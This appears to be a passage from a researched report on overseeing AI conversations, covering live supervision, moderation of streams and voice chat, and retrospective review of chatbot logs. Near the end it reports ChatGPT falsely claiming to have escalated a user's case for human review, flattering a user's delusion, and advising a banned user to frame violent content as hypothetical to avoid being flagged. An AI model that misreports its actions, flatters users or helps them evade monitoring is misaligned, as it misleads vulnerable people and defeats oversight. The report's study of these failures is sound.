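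Reaching people was a bigger obstacle than detecting risk. On a separate set of conversations labelled by clinical experts, Sona's software caught all 58 cases of active suicidal thinking and raised two false alarms among 309 harmless conversations. But many people did not answer the phone. In the second phase, 55 of the 99 people whom clinicians never reached went on to talk to Sona again. If a clinician could join the chat, it might be a better place to reach them than the phone.

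AMIE's debrief avoided this problem because the supervisor was already on the call. The debrief reached patients before they left, but it required a physician's time for the whole conversation.

Other services fall between these two arrangements. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health. A physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, which is quick enough to correct advice about next week's medication but may be too slow for someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

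### Do alerts help people act?

For one supervisor to cover many conversations, software has to flag the ones that need attention. This works only if the supervisor responds to the alerts, and a trial on emergency calls in Copenhagen shows that this can't be assumed.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that monitored calls between the public and medically trained dispatchers. Every second, it estimated from the conversation so far whether somebody's heart had stopped. Dispatchers need to recognise a cardiac arrest quickly so they can send the right crew and tell the caller how to give chest compressions.

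The software identified 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests among the calls it processed between September 2018 and December 2019, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. It also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of the calls it flagged involved a confirmed cardiac arrest, compared with 55.8% of those in which dispatchers suspected one.

When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, it either showed the dispatcher an alert or stayed silent, at random. The main analysis covered 654 of these calls in which a cardiac arrest had really occurred:

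| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The recognition rates in the table are higher than the dispatchers' overall 77.5% because it includes only calls the software also flagged, which were probably the more obvious ones.

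The alerts could have helped if dispatchers had acted on them. They appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest, and following every alert would have caught all 22 arrests that dispatchers in the alert group missed. But 82% of the alerts in that group were false, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt them. Blomberg and colleagues also regretted not giving dispatchers more training in using the system.

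The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers chose its size to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the cases without alerts, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A simple calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. An improvement of 6.8 points would matter a great deal to patients. Dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts to recognise cardiac arrest better without them, which would hide some of the benefit.

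This system was built before today's language models, and a newer one might raise far fewer false alarms. But there seems to have been no later randomised trial of such alerts for dispatchers. A 2025 review of technology in this field, *Cardiac Arrest*, still relied on the Copenhagen result, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, included only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and organising the emergency response.

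The dispatchers also had the advantage of already talking to the caller when the alert appeared, so they knew what had been said and could ask another question immediately. A supervisor of many AI conversations would lack this advantage.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Without alerts, supervisors have to stay attentive through long periods in which nothing goes wrong, and people are bad at this. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour.

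Therabot shows how rare the errors can be. Its roughly 100 users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, the 13 corrections amount to about one in every 2,000 replies. Someone checking a reply every ten seconds would go more than five and a half hours between corrections, on average, and could easily start skimming.

This problem gets worse as the AI system improves, because a supervisor who has read thousands of good replies has good reason to expect another. AMIE's supervisors described their role as mostly observing. They probably had an easier task than a full-time monitor, because each followed one patient at a time, knew that researchers were studying the result, and had to debrief the patient at the end, which gave them a good reason to pay attention.

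Filtering conversations first leaves the supervisor fewer to watch, but most of those may be false alarms. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot of another mental health chatbot, in which software raised ten alerts among 125 people. A clinician reviewed each alert within two hours and decided that none required a phone call. False alarms were to be expected, because the study had excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts and its designers had deliberately made the software sensitive. But after enough false alarms, a clinician may start to assume that the next alert is false too.

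Services can partly address this by keeping shifts short and rotating staff between watching and other work. They can also insert simulated conversations that contain a known error, as airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff check. This gives supervisors something to find and lets the service measure how often they find it. The calculation of AMIE's risk is missing this detection rate.

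### Joining a conversation midway

A supervisor who responds to an alert has to understand the conversation before saying anything useful. Ten minutes of speech at 150 words a minute produces 1,500 words, which take more than six minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Meanwhile, the assistant either keeps talking, possibly making things worse, or leaves the patient waiting. A summary would be quicker to read, but if it leaves out the patient's long flight, the supervisor may miss the blood clot as well.

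The supervisor could join first and ask the patient to explain the problem again. In an emergency this is probably the best choice, because a clinician needs only a few questions to decide whether somebody should go to hospital. For a subtler problem, such as an assistant that has spent weeks encouraging a person to withdraw from friends, a few questions may not be enough, and the person may not think anything is wrong.

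Patients who have been talking to the assistant for some time may not trust a stranger who interrupts to contradict it. Sona told its users that a clinician might contact them, but several were still surprised when one did. One was uncomfortable about giving emergency contact numbers to "a person who called me out of the blue". AMIE's patients, by contrast, knew from the start that a physician was watching, and that physician had already helped some of them connect to the call.

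### Where live supervision is worth the cost

Assigning one physician to watch each conversation saves no physician time during the conversation, since that physician could have interviewed the patient instead. Such supervision is also uncommon. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that most of the studies it examined reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. In some settings, though, this level of supervision is easy to justify.

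A clinical trial is one of them. Before a trial begins, nobody knows how often the system will say something dangerous to a real patient, and the participants have agreed to help find out. A supervisor protects them while the researchers gather evidence, and there are few enough conversations to staff the supervision. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes a lot of resources but think it could be a gold standard for overseeing AI that talks directly to patients.

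Supervision also makes sense when a clinician would be present anyway. The same 2026 review describes ExpandXR, which uses AI characters in exposure exercises. A therapist watches the character throughout and can make the exercise easier or end it. The AI system adds something the therapist could not easily provide alone, so the therapist's time isn't spent only on checking the software.

Crisis services have a similar advantage. They already employ trained people, and a large share of their conversations involve serious risk. A supervisor would therefore have reason to act much more often than one who watches ordinary chats, which should make it easier to stay alert. The supervisor can also do more than stop a reply, for example by sending an ambulance or staying on the line until it arrives.

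For a new commercial service, a company could supervise every conversation at first and reduce the supervision as evidence builds up. If each conversation took 20 minutes of a clinician's time, including a debrief, watching 3,000 of them would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. If none needed to be stopped, the 95% upper bound on the rate of conversations that need stopping would fall to one in 1,000, provided the supervisors noticed every problem. The company would have to start counting again whenever it changed the model in a way that might affect safety, and many companies now make such changes several times a year.

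## What has the moderation of live video and voice chat shown?

Social media companies faced a similar problem when they let people broadcast live. Moderation means finding and acting on material that breaks a platform's rules. A platform can scan the whole of an uploaded video before anyone sees it, but a live stream has no finished file to scan. Facebook opened live video to all its users in 2016, and many online games have voice chat, so social media and game companies have had years to look for substitutes for scanning in advance.

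### The broadcast delay

Radio and television stations met the problem much earlier and responded by holding live programmes in a buffer and transmitting them a few seconds late, often about seven. An operator listens to the undelayed version. If a caller to a phone-in programme says something the station can't broadcast, the operator presses a button that discards the buffered sound before the audience hears it.

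The seven-second radio delay allows a brief prior review, and it works because it doesn't affect the people who are talking. The host and the caller hear each other immediately over the phone line, which is why hosts ask callers to turn their radios down. Only the audience, which isn't waiting to reply, hears the delayed broadcast.

In a conversation with an AI system, the person who needs protection is also the person waiting to reply. If a voice assistant's answers passed through a seven-second buffer, the patient with the swollen calf would wait at least seven seconds after every question. A broadcast station also has only one channel to watch, so it needs only one operator at a time.

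### Two attacks broadcast live

In March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that the video had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 in total before the company removed it. The first user report arrived 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police.

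Facebook never stopped the stream, which ended after 17 minutes. The Associated Press later wrote that Facebook had taken 17 minutes to remove the video, but that figure is the length of the broadcast. The original video was still available 29 minutes after the stream began, when somebody reported it.

Jared Holt, a reporter for Right Wing Watch, disputes the claim that nobody reported the stream while it was live. He said he received a link and reported the stream during the attack, according to Business Insider. If he is right, Facebook lost or overlooked a report that could have brought a reviewer to the stream in time.

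In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen gives Facebook's explanation of why its other safeguards failed. Its detection software needed thousands of examples to learn from, and attacks filmed this way are rare. The software also had to tell them apart from harmless streams of violent video games. If it flagged thousands of games, reviewers might miss the one real attack among them.

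Facebook gave priority to reports about videos that were still live, because it might be able to send help. It had extended this priority to recently ended streams, but only if the user reported them for suicide. The user who first reported the Christchurch video gave a different reason, so the report went through the ordinary procedure. Without priority for that report, a fast team of reviewers was of little use.

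In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, a site used mainly for watching people play video games. Twitch told the Associated Press that it removed the video in less than two minutes. In a statement quoted by BuzzFeed News, the state's governor and attorney general specified that Twitch cut the stream within two minutes "of the onset of violence". The gunman had started streaming before he reached the supermarket, so the stream was longer than the roughly two minutes described in Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022).

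Two minutes from the first shots is the fairer measure, because there was much less reason to stop the stream before then. It is also far better than Facebook did in 2019. But with only one attack on each platform, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better software or staffing, and how much came from a viewer who happened to report quickly.

#### Would a delay have helped?

The New York officials thought two minutes was still too long. After the attorney general's inquiry into the attack, they called for a version of "tape delay" for live streams, according to Next TV's *N.Y. Governor, Attorney General Seek New Social Media Restrictions*.

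Facebook had rejected this idea in 2019. Rosen argued that a delay would not help because people start millions of live broadcasts every day, and that it would slow down the user reports that Facebook relied on to alert the emergency services.

The first argument is strong. Without an operator to stop the broadcast, a delay only means that viewers see the same violence a few seconds later. If people start two million broadcasts a day and each lasts ten minutes, watching them all would take about 333,000 hours a day, the work of nearly 42,000 operators on eight-hour shifts. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers at the time, for everything on the platform.

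The second argument depends on the length of the delay. A seven-second delay would hardly have mattered in Christchurch, where the first recorded report came after 29 minutes. A delay of several minutes would matter, because it would postpone when viewers could first call for help. But only a delay that long would have kept the Buffalo shooting from viewers, since Twitch needed up to two minutes to act. A platform could delay only the streams its software flagged as suspicious, but Facebook's software did not flag the Christchurch stream.

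### Stopping a stream does not remove the recordings

Most people who saw either attack saw a recording. Press reports put the live audience in Buffalo at 22 people, but two minutes was enough for somebody to save the footage, and one copy on another video site drew more than three million views before it was removed.

Platforms can check a recording before anyone sees it. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook computed a hash of the original video, a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise visually similar copies. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, and it later removed about 300,000 that had got through. The software therefore blocked about 80% of the copies Facebook knew about, and the true share is lower if it missed any.

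Copies got through because people kept changing them. Some users edited the video to defeat the software, while others filmed a television or recorded their own screens. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It began matching the soundtrack as well, which could identify a copy even when the picture had changed too much to match.

This success is only partly relevant to conversation with an AI system. Almost all the exposure to the Christchurch video came after the stream ended, when Facebook could block copies of it. A private conversation usually has one listener, and any harm falls on that person during the conversation or when they act on it. Blocking later copies of the advice to rest a swollen calf would not help the patient who has already heard it. The nearest equivalent is to stop the assistant from giving the next patient the same advice, but it may phrase the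 advice differently each time, and the same words may suit another patient.

### Voice chat in games

Voice chat is more like AI conversation than video streams are, because several people talk in real time and nobody would accept a delay. The best-documented case is *Call of Duty*, a series of shooting games in which teammates talk over headsets. Its publisher, Activision, uses a system called ToxMod. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025) explains that ToxMod analyses a transcript and the emotion and volume of speech, and estimates what the speaker intended. Tone matters because friends may trade insults that a stranger would find threatening.

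In 2024 Roblox, a game platform popular with children, published a classifier that works directly from the audio, without first transcribing it, and sorts violations into categories such as bullying and racist language.

Voice chat moderation can detect an insult quickly but still too late to stop it. When Activision introduced ToxMod, it told players that the software would flag speech in real time, but that penalties would not be immediate because some recordings needed further review for context. ToxMod only reports and rates what it finds, and Activision decides on the punishment. By then, teammates have heard the insult, so the system protects them mainly by removing offenders from later matches and deterring other players.

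Activision says its voice chat moderation works. In January 2024 it reported that the number of players exposed to severe abuse in voice chat had fallen by about half since the launch of *Modern Warfare III* the previous November, and that repeat offenders had fallen by 8%. These are the company's own figures, and they compare two periods rather than moderated and unmoderated players. A big launch brings in many new players, some of whom leave within weeks, so exposure might have changed even without moderation.

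ToxMod's staggered rollout made a better test possible. It began operating in North America on 30 August 2023 and reached most other regions on 10 November, but not the Asia-Pacific region. Researchers could have compared changes in abuse between regions with and without it, provided that somebody measured abuse the same way in both. No independent study of this kind seems to have appeared.

The evidence for having a human moderator in the conversation is better, though it comes from text. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (2020) compared moderated and unmoderated group chats on a mental health support app. An automated classifier labeled 5.2% of users' messages toxic in the unmoderated chats and 1.0% in the moderated ones. Neither set contained any severe toxicity, so the study provides little evidence about the worst cases. A moderator who is present can also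 calm an argument before anyone breaks a rule, which later penalties cannot do.

#### Why platforms do not wait for complaints

Software is useful here partly because players report so little. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) describes ToxBuster, a system that detects toxic text chat in games. Many of the players it flagged had received no reports about their chat.

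The researchers looked for a cautious rule for acting without a complaint. Players with more than three chat reports had an average of five flagged lines per match, so the researchers tried using that average as a threshold for everyone else. It identified only about 6.4% of the toxic players whom nobody had reported. A lower threshold would identify more of them, but on weaker evidence. Because players were classified as toxic by software, some of the unreported ones may be false alarms.

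### Layered checks on text chat

DoorDash, a US delivery company, moderates the messages people exchange through its app. Typed messages leave a little more time for checking than speech does, and *SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk by Pereira, describes how the company uses that time. DoorDash used to send every message to a large language model, which was expensive. Now a small, fast model handles the obvious cases, and only the doubtful ones go to the large language model, which scores them on several separate scales.

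A made-up example shows the gain. If the fast model takes 0.05 seconds and settles 95% of messages, and the language model takes two seconds on the rest, the average check takes:

0.05 + (0.05 × 2) = 0.15 seconds

Doubtful messages take more than two seconds to check, which is longer than the average. This delay hardly matters in a text chat about a delivery, but in speech it would cause a long pause each time the result was uncertain.

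Staff can also change the moderation rules without writing code. Before switching on a new rule, they can test it on old messages to see how many harmless ones it would have blocked. Pereira says the system reduced safety incidents while handling millions of messages a day, but the published summary of the talk gives no figures for the reduction.

### An AI show without a working filter

The speakers in all of these cases were human. *Nothing, Forever* was an early case of an AI system speaking to a live audience. The show, a parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began streaming around the clock on Twitch in December 2022. A language model wrote the dialogue, and software turned it into speech and crude animation.

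In February 2023 the main character delivered a stand-up routine that included transphobic and homophobic remarks, and Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days. Its creators, Mismatch Media, said they had switched from OpenAI's Davinci model to Curie, an older and less capable one, because Davinci had been failing. They had also believed that OpenAI's moderation system was checking the text, and learned only afterwards that it was not.

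The failure was avoidable, because *Nothing, Forever* was almost ideally suited to a broadcast delay. It had one channel, its dialogue existed as text before anyone heard it, and no viewer was waiting for the characters to answer. An operator with a seven-second delay could have cut the routine. A small experimental show probably couldn't have afforded to pay people to watch it day and night, but a working filter would have cost little.

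Mismatch Media's mistake is easy to repeat because a missing filter goes unnoticed until the model says something the filter should have blocked. The switch to Curie made such output more likely at a time when nobody was checking. The simplest precaution is to send the system a sentence that the filter should block, and to repeat the test after every change of model.

### Should platforms have to keep moderators on duty?

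In June 2025 the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed two measures for live streams. Services would let users report a stream that showed a risk of imminent physical harm, and would have human moderators available at all times to review such streams and act while they were still live. According to the BBC's *Tech firms face demands to stop illegal content going viral*, the reporting measure would have applied to services of any size that let one user stream to many and might carry illegal activity.

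The proposal addresses one of the faults that Christchurch exposed, since a dedicated category would have kept an urgent report out of the ordinary queue. But it would be expensive for small services, because keeping one moderator on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and illness.

The measure's status is uncertain. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom announced its decisions on the remaining proposals. The announcement, now at the top of Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures, lists new recommendations on child abuse images, grooming, terrorist material and sanctions for users, but no measure on live streams. The minister responsible for online safety, Murray (2026), does not mention one either in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. Both texts summarise a longer set of decisions and neither explains the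 omission, so it does not prove that Ofcom has abandoned the idea. The listed measures are not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object to them. If it does not, Ofcom issues them and they take effect 21 days later.

Some related rules have moved faster. Since 2 November 2026, certain services have needed a written plan for responding to a crisis, according to law firm Reed Smith's guide *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. A crisis here means a serious threat to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content, so the plan could help services respond when copies of the footage spread after an attack. In June, the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) on protecting children online announced that the government also intends to restrict live streaming for under-18s.

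Moderators on duty still need someone to alert them. In September 2026 Ofcom published research on how the design of live-streaming services affects users. According to Reed Smith's summary, safety tools were hard to notice and reporting took substantial effort. A viewer who has to search through menus during an attack may give up, leaving moderators with no report to review.

### Where the comparison breaks down

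An AI provider controls the speaker, unlike a platform that polices millions of people it did not choose and cannot instruct. The provider can change the model's instructions, slow its replies, keep it away from certain subjects or withdraw it altogether. Correcting a fault in a model can protect every later user, whereas banning an abusive player removes only that player. But the same fault can also appear in thousands of conversations at once, while one player's abuse usually affects a single match.

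Penalties also work differently for language models. Activision can let an insult pass and still hope that a suspension will improve the player's behaviour. The threat of suspension does not deter a language model, so detecting its mistakes late helps the current user only if somebody contacts that user.

The largest difference is the missing bystander. Suppose each viewer of a harmful stream has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With *n* viewers, the chance of at least one report is:

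1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 87% for 200 viewers, 20% for 22 viewers and 1% for a single listener. The assumption of independence can fail badly, as it did in Christchurch, where the attacker's stream was advertised on 8chan, a forum where many readers were unlikely to object. But an outsider such as Holt can at least come across a public stream.

People watching a live-streamed shooting also know at once that something is wrong, and a player knows when a teammate has insulted them. A patient alone with a voice assistant that wrongly tells them to rest a swollen calf sees no reason to complain and may be grateful for the advice.

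## What can reading the record afterwards still do?

A patient who doesn't know that the advice was bad won't report it, so the service has to find the conversation itself, which it can do through retrospective review. A clinician who reads the swollen-calf conversation the next morning sees the whole exchange and has time to open the patient's chart, ask a colleague about the risk of a clot and record a decision.

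A reviewer reading the transcript can see what the patient asked next and whether they seemed reassured, whereas a clinician approving a letter has to guess how the patient will understand it. With a voice assistant, though, the transcript is a reconstruction and may not match exactly what the patient heard.

The reviewer can help that patient only by contacting them, and by then it may be too late. The review can help later patients more, if the service corrects the model before it gives them the same advice.

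### From the log to a decision

A chat that ends in human review usually passes through five stages:

1. The service stores the conversation with the account and the time.
2. Software scores the conversation and attaches a flag, an automatic mark that signals a possible problem, if the score is high enough.
3. The flagged conversation joins a queue, ideally with the most urgent cases first.
4. A person reads it and decides whether the flag is right and how serious the problem is.
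5. The service acts, for example by warning or banning the user, contacting someone who can help, or correcting the model.

Many flags never reach a person. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check users' prompts and uploads as well as the model's replies. The typical response is to warn the user or block the reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, describes a separate process for users who seem to be planning to harm others. A small team trained on the company's policies reads their conversations and can ban the users, and OpenAI may tell the police about an imminent threat. At the time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy.

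Flagging a message has no effect if the later stages are missing. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI. They allege that its systems flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm and that nobody intervened, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people*. OpenAI replied that the complaint quoted selected portions of his chats that needed more context. The allegation is at least consistent with Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

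Queues also cause delay. If 1,000 flagged conversations arrive each day and the reviewers can read 900, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After a month it reaches 3,000, and a new case waits more than three days. Sorting by urgency shortens the wait for cases the software marks as urgent but makes the rest wait longer.

The record can also help the same person in a later conversation. OpenAI has ChatGPT carry short safety summaries from earlier chats into later ones, so that the model can interpret a vague question using what the user said before. In more than 4,000 evaluations, these summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some therefore contain mistakes, and a mistaken note about a past crisis could affect how the model treats someone in every later chat.

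### What does a random sample find?

The simplest way to review conversations without relying on flags is to read some at random. A service that reads a fraction *p* of its conversations has a probability *p* of reading any particular bad one. If it reads 1%, it has a 99% chance of missing the conversation with the patient with the swollen calf.

A sample is better at revealing that a fault exists. Suppose a fraction *r* of conversations contain a failure. The chance of seeing at least one failure among *n* randomly chosen conversations is:

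1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some serious problems. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Raicu, *About chatbot psychosis*). The estimate counts messages with these signs, not bad answers, but it gives an idea of how rare serious problems can be in a service's traffic. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed these signs, which would be 560,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time.

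For a service that holds a million conversations a day, 100 of which contain a failure, the results are as follows:

| Conversations read | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 of 100 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 of 100 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 of 100 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 of 100 |

Reading 30,000 conversations at five minutes each takes 2,500 hours. The service would then almost certainly know it had a problem, but about 97 of the 100 people affected would not hear from the service.

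These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure. If they notice only one in three, they need to read about 90,000 conversations to have the same 95% chance.

Reading a random sample of conversations can still reveal common faults. If a model gives poor advice in 2% of conversations about leg pain, reading 150 leg-pain conversations chosen at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. A service can also search for specific problems. OpenAI's report for 2024 under EU rules describes human investigators who searched particular services for particular kinds of harm, such as scams.

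Investigators can also compare accounts, which nobody watching a single chat can do. A request for a persuasive social media post may look innocent until investigators see that 200 accounts asked for nearly the same post on the same day. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 malicious networks using automated tools and human reviewers.

### Scoring every conversation

In call centres, a quality analyst traditionally listens to a few recorded calls from each employee and scores them against a checklist, with items such as whether the employee confirmed the caller's identity and gave the correct information. If an employee takes 1,000 calls a month and the analyst listens to five, the analyst has a 0.5% chance of hearing any given bad call. Newer software transcribes and scores every call.

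Scoring every call removes sampling error, but if the software applies a rule incorrectly, it does so on every call, and scoring more calls does not correct the mistake. A company therefore needs to compare the software's scores with those of human reviewers. The obvious measure is the percentage of calls on which they agree, but it can be very misleading.

Suppose human reviewers judge that five calls in 100 are unacceptable. Software that approves every call agrees with them 95% of the time and catches nothing. Another program that catches four of the five bad calls and wrongly flags four good ones also reaches 95%. A measure called Cohen's kappa separates the two by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

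kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A supplier could advertise 95% agreement for either program, but their kappas differ. For the program that approves everything, chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. For the other, chance agreement is 87.8%, so kappa is 0.59.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. The medical students who labelled turns from earlier AMIE conversations were answering a fairly narrow question, whether a turn contained individualised advice, and at first they agreed on only 80% of turns. A company should have two people score the same calls before it decides what level of agreement to expect from software.

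Whether a review catches an error also depends on the type of error. The AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were poor at noticing omissions, and the swollen-calf conversation goes wrong because of questions the assistant never asks. A specific checklist question, such as "Did the assistant ask about recent travel?", should make the omission easier to find, but only if someone has thought to include it.

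Language models can now look for problems without a fixed checklist. OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of past conversations, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. They found problems that users had complained about, some that were visible only in a change of tone, and some that users apparently had not noticed. Finding the unnoticed problems is especially valuable because complaint buttons and satisfaction surveys would miss them. OpenAI's examples show that the judges can find such problems, but don't show what share they miss.

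#### How long is the queue?

Flagging every suspicious conversation can produce a very long queue. In *Sharetrawl*, a collection of conversations that people have shared publicly from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, several automatic classifiers flagged between 2.8% and 4.8% of the conversations they scored. People choose what to share, so the rates for private chats could be higher or lower.

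If the service with a million conversations and 100 failures a day used software that caught 90 of the failures and flagged 3% of the other conversations, reviewers would have a queue of about 30,000 conversations. Finding 90 failures by random reading would mean reading about 900,000, so the software would cut the work by a factor of 30. Reviewers would still read about 330 conversations for each real failure.

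Some evidence on how much one person can read comes from workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing passages for ChatGPT's first filter. They told *Time* that they read 150 to 250 passages a day, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*. *The dark happenings behind the scenes of ChatGPT* (Bakar, 2025) reports that their employer, Sama, put the figure at 70 per nine-hour shift. At those rates, reviewing 30,000 flags a day would take between 120 and 430 reviewers a day. Conversations are often longer than these passages, so the true number may be higher.

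The service also needs to know what its software failed to flag. It could check by reading 1,000 unflagged conversations. If it found no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%, by the same calculation that applied to AMIE's 100 uneventful conversations. Across 970,000 unflagged conversations a day, that still allows for as many as 2,900 missed failures.

### The Brooks transcripts

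In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged. He came to believe he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. He came out of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Fortune (2025).

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes more than a million words of conversation. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes about 69 hours, so a full-time reviewer would need nearly two weeks for this one user.

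Software can process the same text quickly. Adler ran the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop, which repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's side of the conversation. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

This is good evidence that the pattern was detectable, though a filter that judges one reply at a time would probably miss it. It is weaker evidence that the classifiers would make a good alarm, because they might also flag a long, healthy conversation in which someone asks for encouragement. OpenAI would need to know how often that happens before sending every flagged chat to a reviewer.

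It is also unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on ChatGPT conversations when Brooks was using it. If it was not, the company had a tool that could have drawn attention to him while the delusion was still developing. A review after the first week would have come too late for that week's conversations, but in time for those of the next two weeks. Retrospective review can therefore prevent harm that builds up over many conversations.

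#### A false promise of review

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally". It assured him that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

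None of this had any basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether other software has flagged a conversation. Brooks was sceptical and contacted OpenAI's support team directly, but a less persistent user would have waited for a review that would not happen. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

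Brooks reported severe psychological harm to OpenAI's support team and offered the full transcripts. The team told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. When he protested, they sent a general message saying that chatbots make mistakes and suggesting he give bad replies a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but there was no sign that anyone had read them.

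Adler is sympathetic about the volume of messages and the difficulty of training support staff for users in crisis. But this was the easiest kind of case to find, because the user had noticed the problem himself, assembled the evidence and asked for it to go to the safety or legal team. A better classifier would have helped only if somebody had acted on the result.

Some of the remedies take little effort. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an accurate list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A developer could go further and give the model a real way to report a conversation, though the company would then have to read the reports.

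### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over discussions of gun violence. Some of its safety staff wanted to alert the police, but the company decided not to, as *The Wall Street Journal* first reported.

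The process worked up to the human decision, in that software found the conversations and staff read them and had time to discuss what to do. The disagreement was about when a company should tell the police what someone has said to a chatbot. The policy OpenAI published two months later allowed referrals for imminent threats, but OpenAI had banned the account almost eight months before the attack. A test of imminence suits a dispatcher or a live supervisor better than someone reviewing old conversations, who is more likely to see signs of danger long before an attack.

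A lower threshold has drawbacks too. If OpenAI referred 1,000 people to the police for writing about violence and one of them was planning an attack, the police might visit the other 999. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in distress who had told a chatbot things they could not tell anyone else. Nobody knows whether calling the police would have prevented the shooting.

#### The second account

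Banning an account does not necessarily stop the person from using the service. The shooter opened another account. In September 2026, *Mother Jones* journalist Mark Follman published the first public description of what both accounts contained. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings for CTV News.

According to Follman, the shooter told ChatGPT what had happened to the first account. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged the material and advised presenting violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that it would "never get flagged again". It still refused some later requests. In one case it declined to describe an attack on a college campus, then complied when the shooter added the word "hypothetically".

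The model being monitored could tell users how to avoid detection, which is an unusual weakness in an oversight system. A developer could train the model not to give such advice, and test it, but a general explanation of the rules also helps honest users understand why the service blocked them.

The shooter's final exchanges with ChatGPT, on the day of the attack, were about what times school shootings happen. A reviewer working through a queue would have had hours at most to find them. But the shooter had been using the second account for violent fantasies and images since well before then. The best opportunity was probably to recognise that a banned user had returned. Safety summaries would not help here unless the company had linked the second account to the banned one.

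It is still not known whether OpenAI's systems flagged the second account. Follman asked, but the company declined to answer. OpenAI says it has improved its detection of people who repeatedly break its rules, and that under its new referral procedure it would report the first account to the police if it were discovered today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* still gives revoking access as an example of how the company responds to possible plans for violence. Banning someone without referring them to the police takes a tool away from them, but it also closes the account that reviewers know how to watch.

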